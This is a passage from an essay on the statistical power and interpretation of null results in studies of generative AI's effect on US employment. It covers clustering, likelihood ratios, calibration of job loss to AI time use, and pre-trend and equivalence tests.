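An AI study might have 50,000 workers spread evenly over 250 occupation groups, with a correlation of 0.02 within each group. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Design | Standard error, relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| 50,000 workers in 250 groups | 1.00 |
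| 100,000 workers in the same 250 groups | 0.95 |
| Unlimited workers in the same 250 groups | 0.90 |
| 100,000 workers in 500 groups | 0.71 |
| 2,500 workers in the same 250 groups | 2.18 |

Even an infinitely large survey would cut the standard error by only 10%, because a larger sample doesn't average out shocks that hit whole occupations. Doubling the number of occupations would help much more, but the economy has a limited number of them. A researcher can split "programmers" into finer categories, but the new groups would still share most of their shocks.

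In the last row, each group has only ten workers, so the randomness of who is in the sample outweighs the shared shocks, and the number of workers matters again. The same is true of CPS studies of young workers, including Fairlie and Wu's null result for recent graduates.

### Few clusters and repeated months

Researchers usually handle clustering with cluster-robust standard errors, which allow any pattern of correlation within a cluster but assume that different clusters are independent. With few clusters, the standard errors tend to be too small, so tests find effects that don't exist. Cameron and Miller say "few" has no clear definition and can mean anything from fewer than 20 to fewer than 50 clusters, even when the clusters are the same size.

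Meng and Chen avoid this problem in their CPS comparisons, which have between 207 and 267 occupation groups, built so that each occupation stays within one group when the official codes change. But they had only 22 broad occupation groups when they checked whether occupations with higher exposure scores spend more hours using AI. With so few groups, the significance of the relationship depended on the method. One standard method gave a 95% interval of −0.09 to 0.56, while another gave 0.04 to 0.42, which excludes zero.

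MacKinnon and colleagues recommend including the wild cluster bootstrap in most cases. The researcher fits the model assuming no effect, then makes thousands of artificial datasets by randomly flipping the signs of the errors, always flipping a cluster's errors together. The real result is significant if it is more extreme than nearly all the results from the artificial datasets.

Observations of the same occupation are also correlated over time. An occupation with unusually high unemployment in March will probably still have it in April, so forty months of data on one occupation contain much less information than forty independent observations. Researchers should therefore cluster standard errors by occupation rather than by occupation-month pair. Cameron and Miller make the same point about US states, noting that California's error in 2010 is likely to resemble its error in 2009.

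### Simulating power with placebo effects

A calculated minimum detectable effect is only as accurate as the standard error used in the formula. A more direct check is to add an artificial effect to the data and see how often the study's method detects it.

In 2004, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan used CPS data to test difference-in-differences methods. They picked states at random, pretended those states had adopted a new policy, and estimated its effect. The true effect was zero, so a sound method should have found a significant effect about 5% of the time. According to *Synthetic Difference in Differences* (2018), only methods that allowed for correlation over time within each state passed.

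For AI, a researcher could take CPS data from before 2020, choose a random set of occupations, and pretend that they became exposed to AI in, say, 2016. Repeating this a thousand times without adding any effect shows whether the standard errors are right. The researcher then removes 5% of the jobs from the chosen occupations after 2016 and repeats the thousand runs. The share of significant results is the power to detect a 5% loss, with all the real shocks to occupations left in. The main weakness is that the years before 2020 were calmer than those since, so this method probably overstates the power of a study that uses recent data.

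Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Power*, estimated power using about 9.8 million simulated datasets. The simulations imitate research on digital platforms and business software, but the lessons apply to any difference-in-differences study. With 500 units, a modest effect of 0.2 standard deviations and independent errors, power was 92%. When each period's error had a correlation of 0.5 with the previous period's, power fell to 76%, and at 0.7 it fell to 70%. With 200 units and a correlation of 0.7, it was 34%. The CPS comparisons have about 200 to 270 occupation groups, but each group is an average over many workers, so these percentages don't carry over directly.

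A researcher who knows the correlation over time can allow for it in advance, and in the simulations this accounted for nearly all of the loss. But a short run of data gives a poor estimate of the correlation. With five periods before the treatment and a true correlation of 0.3, the simple estimate averaged −0.12, which would lead a researcher to plan as if there were no problem.

Missing data reduce power further, and the usual formulas don't account for this. When 30% of observations were missing at random, power fell by a further 8 to 11 percentage points. The loss was larger when treated units left the data because they were doing badly, which shrank the estimated effect toward zero. In one design, power fell from 72% to 44%. Unemployment studies face a similar risk. If workers who lose exposed jobs stop looking for work, they no longer count as unemployed, and the estimated effect of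 AI on unemployment shrinks.

### How strongly a null favors no effect

Power is a property of the design. Once the estimate is in, a likelihood ratio shows how strongly it supports one possible effect over another. It divides the probability of getting this estimate if the true effect were zero by the probability of getting it if the true effect were some rival size, d. For an estimate b with standard error s and a normal distribution, the ratio is

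exp{[(b − d)² − b²] / 2s²}

For the unemployment gap, b is 0.21 and s is 0.186.

| Rival effect | Support for zero over the rival |
|---|---|
| 0.21 points | about 1 to 2 (the rival fits better) |
| 0.42 points | 1 to 1 |
| 0.50 points | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.75 points | about 35 to 1 |
| 1.00 point | about 4,300 to 1 |

The data almost rule out a one-point rise. A half-point rise is only slightly less plausible than no rise, and any rise between zero and 0.42 points fits the data better than no rise. Someone who initially thought a half-point rise was twice as likely as no rise should still think it slightly more likely.

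The estimate of 0.21 is more informative than the lack of statistical significance alone. A null result would occur 95% of the time if the true effect were zero and about 23% of the time if it were half a point, so a null result alone would favor zero by about 4 to 1. The estimate reduces that ratio to less than 2 to 1 because it is closer to half a point than most null results would be.

The 4,300 figure is sensitive to the standard error, and rounding that to 0.19 cuts the figure to about 3,100. A larger problem is that the formula, like the equivalence test, ignores drift of the kind in Meng and Chen's placebo period, when the gap widened by 0.31 points. If the gap typically drifts by 0.3 points for reasons unrelated to AI, the effective standard error rises to about 0.35, and the support for zero over a one-point rise falls to about 10 to 1. This assumption is pessimistic, since much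 of the 0.31 may be sampling error. But it would also put the minimum detectable effect at about one point, so Massenkoff and McCrory's cautious figure may be more realistic.

We can use the same formula to judge how strong the evidence from the hiring result is. When an estimate is only just significant, the data favor an effect of exactly that size over zero by about 7 to 1, and any other effect over zero by less.

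### Why power computed from the result adds nothing

After a null result, some researchers calculate the study's power assuming that the true effect equals the estimate. If this "observed power" is high, they take the null as good evidence of no effect. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 scientific journals recommending power calculations after an experiment, and showed that high observed power does not make a null good evidence of no effect.

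Observed power adds no information beyond the p-value, because both depend only on how many standard errors the estimate is from zero. A result right at the 5% threshold always has an observed power of about 50%, so in a test like this a null result cannot have more than that. The unemployment gap's p-value of 0.26 gives an observed power of 20%, as it would in a study of any size. The invented Study A and Study B from the first section, with standard errors of 0.5 and 4, both have an observed power of about 5%, although only Study A rules out a 5% loss of jobs.

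Observed power can even rank studies in the wrong order. Suppose a second study also estimated a rise of 0.21 points, but with a standard error of 0.12. Its observed power would be 42%, higher than the first study's, so by this reasoning its null would be better evidence of no effect. But its p-value would be 0.08, which means zero fits its data worse than it fits the first study's.

Power calculated for an effect chosen in advance doesn't have quite the same flaw, but Hoenig and Heisey warn against treating the minimum detectable effect as an upper limit on the true one. For the unemployment gap, a true rise of 0.55 points would have given a significant result 84% of the time, but the data do not exclude it because the 95% interval runs to 0.58. The minimum detectable effect can also be too high a limit. The Budget Lab comparison could reliably detect only a 9% loss, but its interval excludes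 losses above about 5%, because the estimate happened to be positive. In both cases the interval is the better guide to what the data exclude.

Some power calculations done after the data are in are still useful. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), a blog post on statistical practice, notes earlier warnings against extending the criticism of observed power to all of them. A calculation based on the standard error and an effect size chosen for reasons outside the data can be used to compare two designs, or to judge whether another year of data would probably settle the question. It can also help when a study reports "no significant effect" with a standard error but no interval. For studies that can report everything, MDRC recommends giving both the minimum detectable effect and the estimate with its standard error or interval.

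## How much job loss present AI use could cause

Power calculations show the smallest effect a study could have detected, but not whether AI could have caused an effect that large by the time of the study. In late 2024, US workers used generative AI for about 4% of their working time and reported that it saved them roughly a third of that amount. If employers had cut jobs in proportion to all the time saved, employment would have fallen by only about 1.4%. A study that could detect only losses of 5% or more would probably have found nothing, even if employers had made all those cuts.

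To judge a null result on AI and jobs, we need to know how much people were using AI at the time and how many jobs that much use could have removed. Similarly, a drug trial that gives patients a tiny dose and finds no side effects provides little evidence about the safety of a normal dose.

### How much working time involves AI

The main US figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 each quarter (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI in the Labor Market*). Workers who used generative AI for their job in the past week report on how many days they used it and for how long, choosing from brackets. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, turn each answer into a lower and an upper limit and report the midpoint. For someone who works 40 hours over five days and uses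 AI every day for "15 minutes to 1 hour", the limits are 1.25 and 5 hours, and the midpoint is about 3.1 hours, or 8% of their working hours.

According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of all work time spent using AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. These figures are very uncertain because the survey records answers in brackets. In their first paper on the survey, Bick, Blandin and Deming gave only a range, from 1% to 5% of work hours.

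To measure time savings, the survey asks users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, put the total at 1.4% of all work hours in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. These figures are low partly because they cover all workers, most of whom don't use AI. Users reported saving 5.4% of their hours (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025, *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*).

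Workers saved about 0.34 hours, or roughly 20 minutes, per hour of AI use at both dates. Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025) quotes a matching finding that workers are 33% more productive in each hour they use AI.

If the full 2.2% had turned into job losses, the United States, where about 160 million people work, would have roughly 3.5 million fewer jobs. But exposure studies compare occupations with each other, so they can't detect a loss that falls evenly on every occupation. The loss they could have detected depends on how much more AI time the exposed occupations have than the others.

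### From AI time to jobs

Meng and Chen connect AI time to employment with one equation:

Δlog L = −q × D × u

Here L is employment in an occupation, and Δlog L is the change in its natural logarithm, which is close to the percentage change when the change is small. The other three terms are:

- u, the occupation's observed exposure, which is Massenkoff and McCrory's score between 0 and 1 based on use of Claude.
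- D, the number that converts the score into AI hours. It equals AI hours in the whole economy divided by the average score. For the re-estimated Budget Lab comparison, which ends in early 2026, D is 0.46, and the published figures imply AI hours of about 6% and an average score of about 0.13.
- q, the response, or how much employment falls for each unit of working time that involves AI.

The first two terms come from data, and q is the unknown. If q is 0, AI use has removed no jobs. If q is 1, employment has fallen about as much as if every hour spent with AI had disappeared. At the full-conversion benchmark, q equals the time saved per AI hour, and all the saved time has become fewer jobs. Meng and Chen put this benchmark at 0.36 for the Budget Lab dates and 0.35 for Chandar's.

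Computer programmers, for example, have a score of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.46 means they use AI for 34.5% of their working time. At 0.36 hours saved per hour of AI use, AI saves them 12.4% of their time. If all the time saved were converted into job cuts, Δlog L would be −0.124, a fall of 11.7%, or about 11,700 jobs in an occupation of 100,000. An occupation with a score of zero would lose none.

Computer and mathematical jobs as a group allow a rough check of the equation. Their average score is about 0.33, so the equation predicts that workers in these jobs use AI for 15% of their work hours and save 5.5% of their time. They reported using it for 11.8% of their hours in early 2026, and Bick and colleagues recorded time savings of 3.9%. If all the saved time became job cuts, the group would lose about 4% of its jobs, and the equation overstates this loss by more than a third.

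AI could cause more job loss than full conversion implies. The survey covers only people who have jobs. If a company replaces its call center with a chatbot, the people who worked there have no saved time to report, so their lost jobs don't raise the benchmark. Employers may also stop hiring because they expect AI to improve. Meng and Chen allow for this by letting q go above the benchmark, and even above 1. Still, I think full conversion is a pessimistic guess for most workplaces, because workers can spend saved time on more output, better work or longer breaks, and because people probably overstate how much time a tool saves them.

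### Turning an interval into a bound

Meng and Chen ask how large q could be without contradicting the employment data. For a trial value of q, they use the equation to calculate the fall in each occupation. They then add up the occupations, weighted by their 2022 employment, to predict the change in the exposed group and in the comparison group. The difference is the predicted relative loss. They look for the largest q for which this loss is no worse than the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

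A shortcut gives nearly the same bound on q. In the re-estimated Chandar comparison, the average score is 0.31 higher in the exposed quarter of occupations than in the least exposed quarter, D is 0.36, and the lower end of the interval is −4.9%. The bound is therefore about 0.049/(0.36 × 0.31) = 0.44. The full calculation gives 0.45 because the most exposed occupations make up less of their group as they shrink, so the group's total falls a little more slowly than the shortcut assumes.

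| Comparison | Lower end of 95% interval | Bound on q | Full-conversion benchmark | Relative loss under full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab, re-estimated | −5.0% | 0.39 | 0.36 | about 4.6% |
| Chandar, re-estimated | −4.9% | 0.45 | 0.35 | about 3.8% |
| Employer survey, 686 occupations | −2.2% per standard deviation of AI use | 0.54 to 0.63 | about 0.35 | 1.2% to 1.4% per standard deviation |

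All three null results are compatible with every hour saved by AI having become an hour of lost employment, because each interval includes the loss this would cause. For the Budget Lab dates, the interval extends to about 23 minutes of lost employment per hour of AI use, and workers report saving about 22 minutes.

If q were 1, exposed occupations would have lost about 12% of their jobs relative to the others by early 2026. The comparisons rule that out, provided AI time follows the scores. But full conversion would have been hard to detect. With a standard error of 3.2 points, the Budget Lab comparison had only about a 30% chance of a significant result if the true loss was 4.6%.

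Full conversion still fits the data worse than no effect does. The Budget Lab estimate is positive, at +1.3%, so the likelihood ratio favors no effect over full conversion by about 5 to 1. For Chandar's comparison, the ratio is about 3 to 1. The two ratios can't be multiplied because both studies use the same survey over overlapping years. An equivalence test with the 90% interval would narrowly reject full conversion for the Budget Lab comparison but not for Chandar's. Meng and Chen use the stricter 95% interval, and I wouldn't want a conclusion about the whole labor market to depend on which interval a researcher prefers.

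The employer survey is more precise, but AI use was lower during the period it covers. For the six survey rounds behind the May 2025 figures, Meng and Chen put AI hours at 0, 0, 3.0%, 3.2%, 4.1% and 4.9%. The average is 2.5%, about half the May 2025 level. If they instead set May 2023 at 2.5%, as another data source suggests, the average rises to about 3%, so the table gives a range for the bound.

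This survey's estimate, a 0.7% loss per standard deviation of AI use, is about halfway between no effect and full conversion, so it hardly favors either. The standard error would have to be 51% to 64% smaller for the same estimate to exclude full conversion.

### Does AI time follow the exposure scores?

These bounds assume that an occupation's AI hours are proportional to its score, so an occupation with a score of zero has none. This is doubtful because a zero score only means that Claude's records contain too little work use for the occupation's tasks to count. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), in more than 80% of occupations at least a fifth of workers use AI. In the two CPS comparisons, at least 71% of the comparison group's employment is in occupations with a score of zero, so the calculation treats most of the group as never using AI.

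Meng and Chen's alternative is affine hours, where every occupation has some AI time regardless of its score, and the score adds to it:

AI hours = a + ρ × D × u

With a = 0 and ρ = 1, this is the proportional case. A smaller ρ means AI time is spread more evenly, and a rises to keep the national total the same. Meng and Chen estimated ρ at 0.23 by comparing the scores with survey hours across 22 broad occupation groups.

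With ρ at 0.23 and national AI hours of 6%, an occupation with a zero score would have AI hours of about 4.6%, and programmers would have about 12.5% instead of the earlier 34.5%. The gap in AI time between the exposed and comparison groups would shrink by more than three-quarters, and so would the effect of full conversion. The relative loss in the Budget Lab comparison would be about 1%, and the study would have had a 6% chance of detecting it, barely above the 5% false-positive rate. The bound on q would be about 1.7, so the data could not exclude a loss of more than an hour of employment for each hour of AI use.

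The CPS comparisons could rule out full conversion only if ρ were above 1.10 for the Budget Lab dates and above 1.31 for Chandar's. But ρ can't exceed 1 if the formula holds for every occupation and matches the national total, because a higher value would give negative AI hours to the 379 occupations with a score of zero.

The estimate of 0.23 is uncertain because it rests on only 22 groups, and Meng and Chen warn that the pattern across these groups may not hold among the occupations within them. Data on computer and mathematical jobs suggest a value between 0.23 and 1. Their AI hours in early 2026 would have been about 8% at 0.23, or about 15% if hours were proportional. The survey figure was 11.8%, up from 9.7% in late 2025, and it rose to 15.1% in the next quarter, so the figures for a single group are clearly noisy.

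I think this is another reason for caution about the CPS nulls. They don't exclude full conversion even with proportional hours, which is the favorable case for them. If AI use were spread more evenly, they would be even weaker evidence.

### One response for every occupation

The calibration also gives every occupation the same q, so two occupations with the same score and the same AI time lose the same share of employment, whatever the AI does in them.

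*Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper using data on firms' exposure to AI from 2010 to 2023, links higher average exposure across an occupation's tasks to lower labor demand. The loss is smaller when the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can move their effort to the others. For example, if AI does three of a paralegal's ten tasks completely, the paralegal can spend more time on the other seven. If AI instead does 30% of each task, the average exposure could be the same, but the paralegal has no obvious task to move to.

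Employment of software developers may have responded unusually strongly to AI. In the Federal Reserve study *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) found that employment growth in programming-intensive occupations slowed sharply after ChatGPT's release, and that the industries where coders work don't explain the slowdown. Coder employment has still grown in recent years.

If q varies across occupations, the bound applies to something like an average over the exposed group, so it doesn't rule out larger losses in particular occupations. For example, q would average 0.36 if it were 0.72 for programmers and some other workers, and zero in occupations with an equal amount of AI time. The programmers would then lose 22% of their jobs, but the overall comparison would look the same as if everyone had a q of 0.36.

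### Choices made after the results

Meng and Chen made all their calibration choices after they knew the results, including which occupations to keep. They kept occupations with enough CPS records in every quarter up to September 2022, which left 352 for the Budget Lab comparison. Extending the requirement into 2026 leaves 344 or 342 and lowers the estimate from +1.3% to +0.9% or +0.8%. Dropping the requirement raises it to +1.6%.

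These shifts are tiny next to a standard error of three points, but they could matter because the bound of 0.39 is very close to the benchmark of 0.36. If the interval's width stayed the same, the different choices would put the bound between about 0.37 and 0.43. That whole range is above the benchmark, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of rule. Readers should be equally unimpressed by a claim to exclude the benchmark by a similar margin.

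Meng and Chen also ran the Budget Lab comparison after subtracting the 2015 to 2019 trend in the employment gap. In an earlier version of this calculation, which used 499 random reweightings of the data, or draws, the bound fell below the benchmark and appeared to exclude full conversion. After a numerical audit, they increased the number of draws to 1,996,000. The bound rose to 0.385, above the benchmark of 0.359, so it no longer excluded full conversion.

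With 499 draws, the lower end of a 95% interval depends on roughly the twelfth-lowest result, which changes with the random numbers used. Meng and Chen now report a simulation error of 0.0005 for the bound. Since this error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, it would have been about 0.03 with 499. That is larger than the distance between the bound and the benchmark, so whether the study excluded full conversion was largely a matter of chance.

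Running more draws reduces the randomness of the simulation but not the uncertainty in the survey. Starting the trend in 2017 gives a bound of 0.370, even closer to the benchmark. Adjusting Chandar's comparison for earlier trends moves its bound in the opposite direction, to between 0.50 and 0.56.

### Another way to set the expected effect

The benchmark depends on what workers say about their own time, but economists can also estimate the expected effect from the tasks AI can do. The best-known attempt, Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), uses Hulten's theorem, under which the economy-wide productivity gain equals the share of activity that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on it.

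In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", Daron Acemoglu estimates that within ten years AI will affect about 4.6% of tasks, weighted by value, and cut labor costs on them by about 27%. Labor is only part of the cost of a task, so the total cost of these tasks falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, which he treats as an upper estimate.

In Acemoglu's calculation, AI cuts labor by 27% on 4.6% of tasks, which saves about 1.2% of all labor over ten years. Workers in the survey reported already saving 2.2% in 2026. The two figures measure different things, since Acemoglu counts only tasks where using AI would pay for itself, while workers may report time savings that no employer could turn into a lower wage bill. But if the survey is even roughly right, his estimate is low.

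The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework with newer inputs. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), those inputs are 10% of GDP affected in the short run and 15% over two decades, with labor savings of 25% from current tools and perhaps 40% later.

The next table shows the relative job loss that the Budget Lab comparison would have to detect for each estimate if all the saved labor resulted in fewer jobs. The calculation assumes proportional hours and the current standard error of 3.2 points.

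| Estimate | Work affected × labor saving | Labor saved | Relative loss in exposed jobs | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 4.6% × 27% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 13% |
| Workers' reports, early 2026 | 6% × 36% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 30% |
| Penn Wharton, current tools | 10% × 25% | 2.5% | 5.3% | 38% |
| Penn Wharton, two decades | 15% × 40% | 6.0% | 13% | 98% |

If Acemoglu is right, this kind of study should produce null results for years. Those results would be only weak evidence for his view, because the study would usually produce them under the next two rows as well. The comparison could reliably detect an effect only under the last row.

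Acemoglu's critics mostly think he leaves too much out. The LessWrong post *contra acemoglu on ai* argues that he claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but sets aside the most important channels, such as faster research. That objection matters more for growth than for present job losses. For jobs, the bigger gap is that Hulten's theorem is about productivity and doesn't determine how much of the saved labor leads to unemployment, lower wages or different work.

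Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model that step in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute. In their modest scenario, AI affects 4% of tasks by 2030, close to Acemoglu's figure. It does half of the affected work alone and assists workers with the other half, and one new task for people appears for every two that it automates. Some displaced workers find jobs in other occupations, and wages adjust. Employment in office, sales, professional and managerial jobs ends up 0.5% below its mid-2026 level, and national unemployment is 0.1 points higher. The CPS comparisons could not distinguish a loss that small from zero.

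## Pre-trend diagnostics: whether the comparison was sound before AI arrived

If employers had turned all the time saved by AI into job cuts, exposed occupations would have lost about 4.6% of their jobs relative to the others by early 2026. That is little more than 1% a year, and occupations often grow at rates that differ by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI. Apart from sampling error, a difference-in-differences estimate is the sum of two parts:

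estimate = effect of AI + drift

Drift is the difference in growth between the two groups that would have occurred without AI. It is zero under parallel trends. In the invented example below, each gap is the exposed group's growth over four years minus the comparison group's.

| Exposed occupations before AI | Gap, 2018–22 | True effect of AI | Gap, 2022–26 (the estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already falling behind | −3 points | 0 | −3 points |
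| Already pulling ahead | +3 points | −3 points | 0 |

In the first row, a researcher who looks only at the years since 2022 blames AI for a loss it did not cause. In the second row, exposed occupations had been growing faster than other occupations, perhaps because companies were hiring software staff quickly. AI then removes 3% of their jobs, but the researcher reports a null result.

### The usual check is a null result too

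Researchers usually use an event study to check whether the groups were already diverging before treatment. The design passes this pre-trend test if no pre-treatment estimate differs significantly from zero. With two pre-treatment dates, the test is a difference-in-differences between them. Egami and Yamauchi (2022), in *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Designs*, stress that a result near zero cannot confirm parallel trends, because groups that moved together until 2022 could still have separated afterwards even without AI. If the parallel trends assumption covers only the years after treatment, as some versions do, a failed test is just indirect evidence against the design, according to *The role of parallel trends in event study settings* (2020).

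Passing a pre-trend test is also a null result, and it can come from low power as easily as any other null can. Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, found 70 papers with an event-study plot in three leading economics journals from 2014 to mid-2018. Twelve had the data and standard errors he needed, and none of those discussed how large a pre-trend its data could reject.

For each paper, Roth calculated how steep a straight-line drift would have to be for the test to catch it 80% of the time. The bias from such a drift was often about as large as the effect the paper reported, and sometimes larger. In the worst case, even a drift the test would catch half the time produced a bias larger than the reported effect, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

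Consider a case with no true effect, where the estimates for one period before the treatment and one after are equally noisy. A steady drift between the groups moves both estimates equally far from zero, so a researcher with a 50% chance of noticing the drift beforehand also has a 50% chance of mistaking it for an effect afterwards, ten times the intended 5%. Adding periods after the treatment makes this worse because the drift accumulates, though extra earlier periods help if the drift is a straight line.

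Roth notes that his sample includes only published papers, which journals may have chosen partly because their pre-trends were insignificant, so his results may overstate the problem. A drift that steepens over time would be harder to detect than the straight-line drifts he considered, and one that levels off would be easier.

The AI studies have the same weakness. Meng and Chen applied their version of the Budget Lab comparison to early 2015 through early 2019. The interval they report implies a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the chance of noticing a drift over those four years was:

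| Drift per year | Drift over four years | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 2 points | 11% |
| 1 point | 4 points | 29% |
| 1.15 points | 4.6 points | 37% |
| 2 points | 8 points | 81% |

The third row is a drift just large enough to hide full conversion. The check would have missed it almost two times in three.

### Reporting only the designs that pass

Researchers who fail the test often change the design or drop the paper, so readers mostly see designs that passed. Roth shows that this selection can make the remaining bias worse. With one earlier estimate, the average estimate among designs that pass is

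effect + drift + c × (average earlier estimate among passes − true earlier gap)

Here c is the covariance of the two estimates divided by the variance of the earlier one. It is usually positive because both measure change from the same base date.

Suppose exposed occupations are pulling ahead by 4 points per period, each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, and c is 0.5. The design passes about 48% of the time, and in those cases the estimated drift averages about 2.4 points. The estimate is often too low because the sample happened to include too few exposed workers at the base date, which also makes their later growth look too fast. On average, the later estimate is then 4.8 points too high instead of 4, so a true loss of 4% from AI would look like a small gain.

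Roth proves that passing the test always worsens the bias when the drift keeps moving in one direction and the errors are equally noisy at every date and equally correlated between any two dates. In the twelve papers he examined, the extra bias was sometimes as large as the original bias for the first period after treatment, and up to about half as large for the average over all post-treatment periods.

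Passing a pre-trend test is still some evidence that a design is sound, because sound designs pass more often than unsound ones. The strength of that evidence depends on the test's power. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that exposed occupations were drifting by 4 points over four years. A design with that drift passes the check above 71% of the time, and a design with no drift passes 95% of the time. After a pass, the reader should still put the chance of drift at about 43%.

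### Placebo periods

In a placebo test, researchers apply the same design to years without the treatment. Since AI could not have affected those years, any estimate other than zero is drift or sampling error. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) describes a common version in which researchers pretend the treatment began several periods early and apply the estimator from the main analysis.

Meng and Chen ran placebo tests of their employment comparisons over windows as long as the ones they used for AI. The last two rows come from the regression on employer survey data. The first of these compares occupations only within broad groups, such as office jobs, and the second compares them across all groups.

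| Comparison | Placebo window | Placebo estimate and 95% interval | Estimate for the AI years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab, re-estimated | early 2015 to early 2019 | +0.8% (−5.0% to +6.1%) | +1.3% |
| Chandar, re-estimated | early 2015 to mid-2017 | −3.9% (−9.2% to +0.9%) | +0.6% |
| Employer survey, within broad groups | May 2016 to May 2019 | +1.0% (−1.4% to +3.4%) | −0.7% |
| Employer survey, across broad groups | May 2016 to May 2019 | −1.6% (−3.5% to +0.3%) | −2.7% |

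All four placebo intervals contain zero, so every design passes the usual check, but the last row shows that passing can be weak evidence of a sound comparison. Its estimate for 2022 to 2025 is a loss of 2.7% for each standard deviation of AI use, with an interval from −4.1% to −1.3%, which taken alone would be a significant sign of job loss. But the occupations that now use AI most were already falling behind by 1.6% in 2016 to 2019, more than half as fast. If that was the true drift in those years, the placebo test had only about a 38% chance of detecting it.

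The drift in the third row has the opposite sign. Within broad groups, the occupations that now use AI most grew slightly faster than the others before the pandemic. If that trend continued, it could be masking part of a job loss from AI.

A placebo test is useful only if its years resemble the years under study. The late 2010s were calm, with nothing like the pandemic hiring boom or the rise in interest rates that followed, so passing a placebo test on those years shows only that the design works in calm periods.

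### Equivalence tests for pre-trends

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of recent methods, points out that with enough precision researchers will nearly always reject exactly parallel trends. A study of millions of payroll records could therefore fail a pre-trend test because of a drift too small to matter, while a small survey could pass despite a large one.

Equivalence tests correct both faults by requiring evidence that the earlier differences were small. They work like the two one-sided tests, but researchers apply them to the years before the treatment. Dette and Schumann (2023), in *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation*, start from the gaps at each of T earlier dates, β₁ to β_T, all measured relative to the last date before treatment. They offer three summaries of the gaps to compare with a margin:

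- the maximum, the largest |β|;
- the average, |(β₁ + … + β_T)/T|;
- the root mean square, √[(β₁² + … + β_T²)/T].

The average is suitable only when the gaps all have the same sign. Gaps of +3 points in 2016 and −3 points in 2018 average to zero, even though the groups' trends were far from parallel.

If no margin is obvious, Dette and Schumann recommend reporting the smallest one that would pass, and they note that Hartman and Hidalgo proposed a similar "equivalence confidence interval" in 2018. For a placebo with a single estimate, that margin is the absolute value of the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. If the margin is small compared with the effect of interest, drift is unlikely to explain the result.

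| Comparison | Smallest margin that passes | Relative loss under full conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab, re-estimated | 5.5% | about 4.6% |
| Chandar, re-estimated | 8.1% | about 3.8% |
| Employer survey, within broad groups | 3.0% | 1.2% to 1.4% |
| Employer survey, across broad groups | 3.2% | 1.2% to 1.4% |

In every row, the earlier data cannot exclude a drift larger than the loss that full conversion would cause, so none of these designs has shown that its two groups were parallel enough to test for that loss. The unemployment comparison also fails at a half-point margin. Its placebo estimate is 0.31 points, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.68, and the smallest margin it passes is about 0.6 points.

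Bilinski and Hatfield take a different approach, which Dette and Schumann also describe. They estimate the effect twice, once with the standard model and once with a model that adds a particular kind of drift, such as a straight line. They then test whether the two estimates are close:

|effect without the trend − effect with the trend| < margin

Removing the pre-AI trend shows how much drift changes the estimate. When Meng and Chen removed a 2015–2019 trend, the Budget Lab estimate went from +1.3% to +1.6% and the Chandar estimate from +0.6% to +0.2%. These changes are small, though a formal test would also need the standard error of each change. The approach covers only the kind of drift the researcher includes, whereas Dette and Schumann's tests check for any difference between the groups.

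These tests are informative about the years after 2022 only if the past is a guide to them. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) explicitly assumes that if the earlier violations are below an acceptable level fixed in advance, the later ones are no worse than the earlier ones. Under this assumption, the researcher can compute a confidence interval that stays valid after the design passes and is wider when the earlier violations were larger.

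### Widening the interval

A test ends in a verdict, but researchers can also carry the doubt about drift into the final estimate. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, do this by limiting how far drift after the treatment may differ from drift before it. Write δ(t) for the drift up to date t. Their first restriction compares sizes:

|δ(t+1) − δ(t)| ≤ M̄ × largest change between consecutive dates before treatment

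If M̄ is 1, drift after the treatment can be as fast as the worst seen before it, in either direction. If M̄ is 0, the restriction reduces to parallel trends. The other main restriction limits how sharply a trend may bend:

|[δ(t+1) − δ(t)] − [δ(t) − δ(t−1)]| ≤ M

When M is 0, the earlier trend continues in a straight line, and a larger M lets it bend more. The first restriction suits economic shocks that come and go, and the second suits slow changes such as an aging workforce.

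For example, the unemployment gap between the most exposed workers and unexposed workers widened by 0.31 points from late 2015 to early 2019 and by 0.21 points from late 2022 to early 2026. Treating these as one step before AI and one step after gives the following ranges, which do not account for sampling error.

| Assumption about drift since 2022 | Rise in the gap due to AI |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 points |
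| Up to half the earlier drift (M̄ = 0.5) | 0.06 to 0.37 points |
| Up to the earlier drift (M̄ = 1) | −0.10 to 0.52 points |
| Up to twice the earlier drift (M̄ = 2) | −0.41 to 0.83 points |
| The earlier trend continued exactly (M = 0) | −0.10 points |
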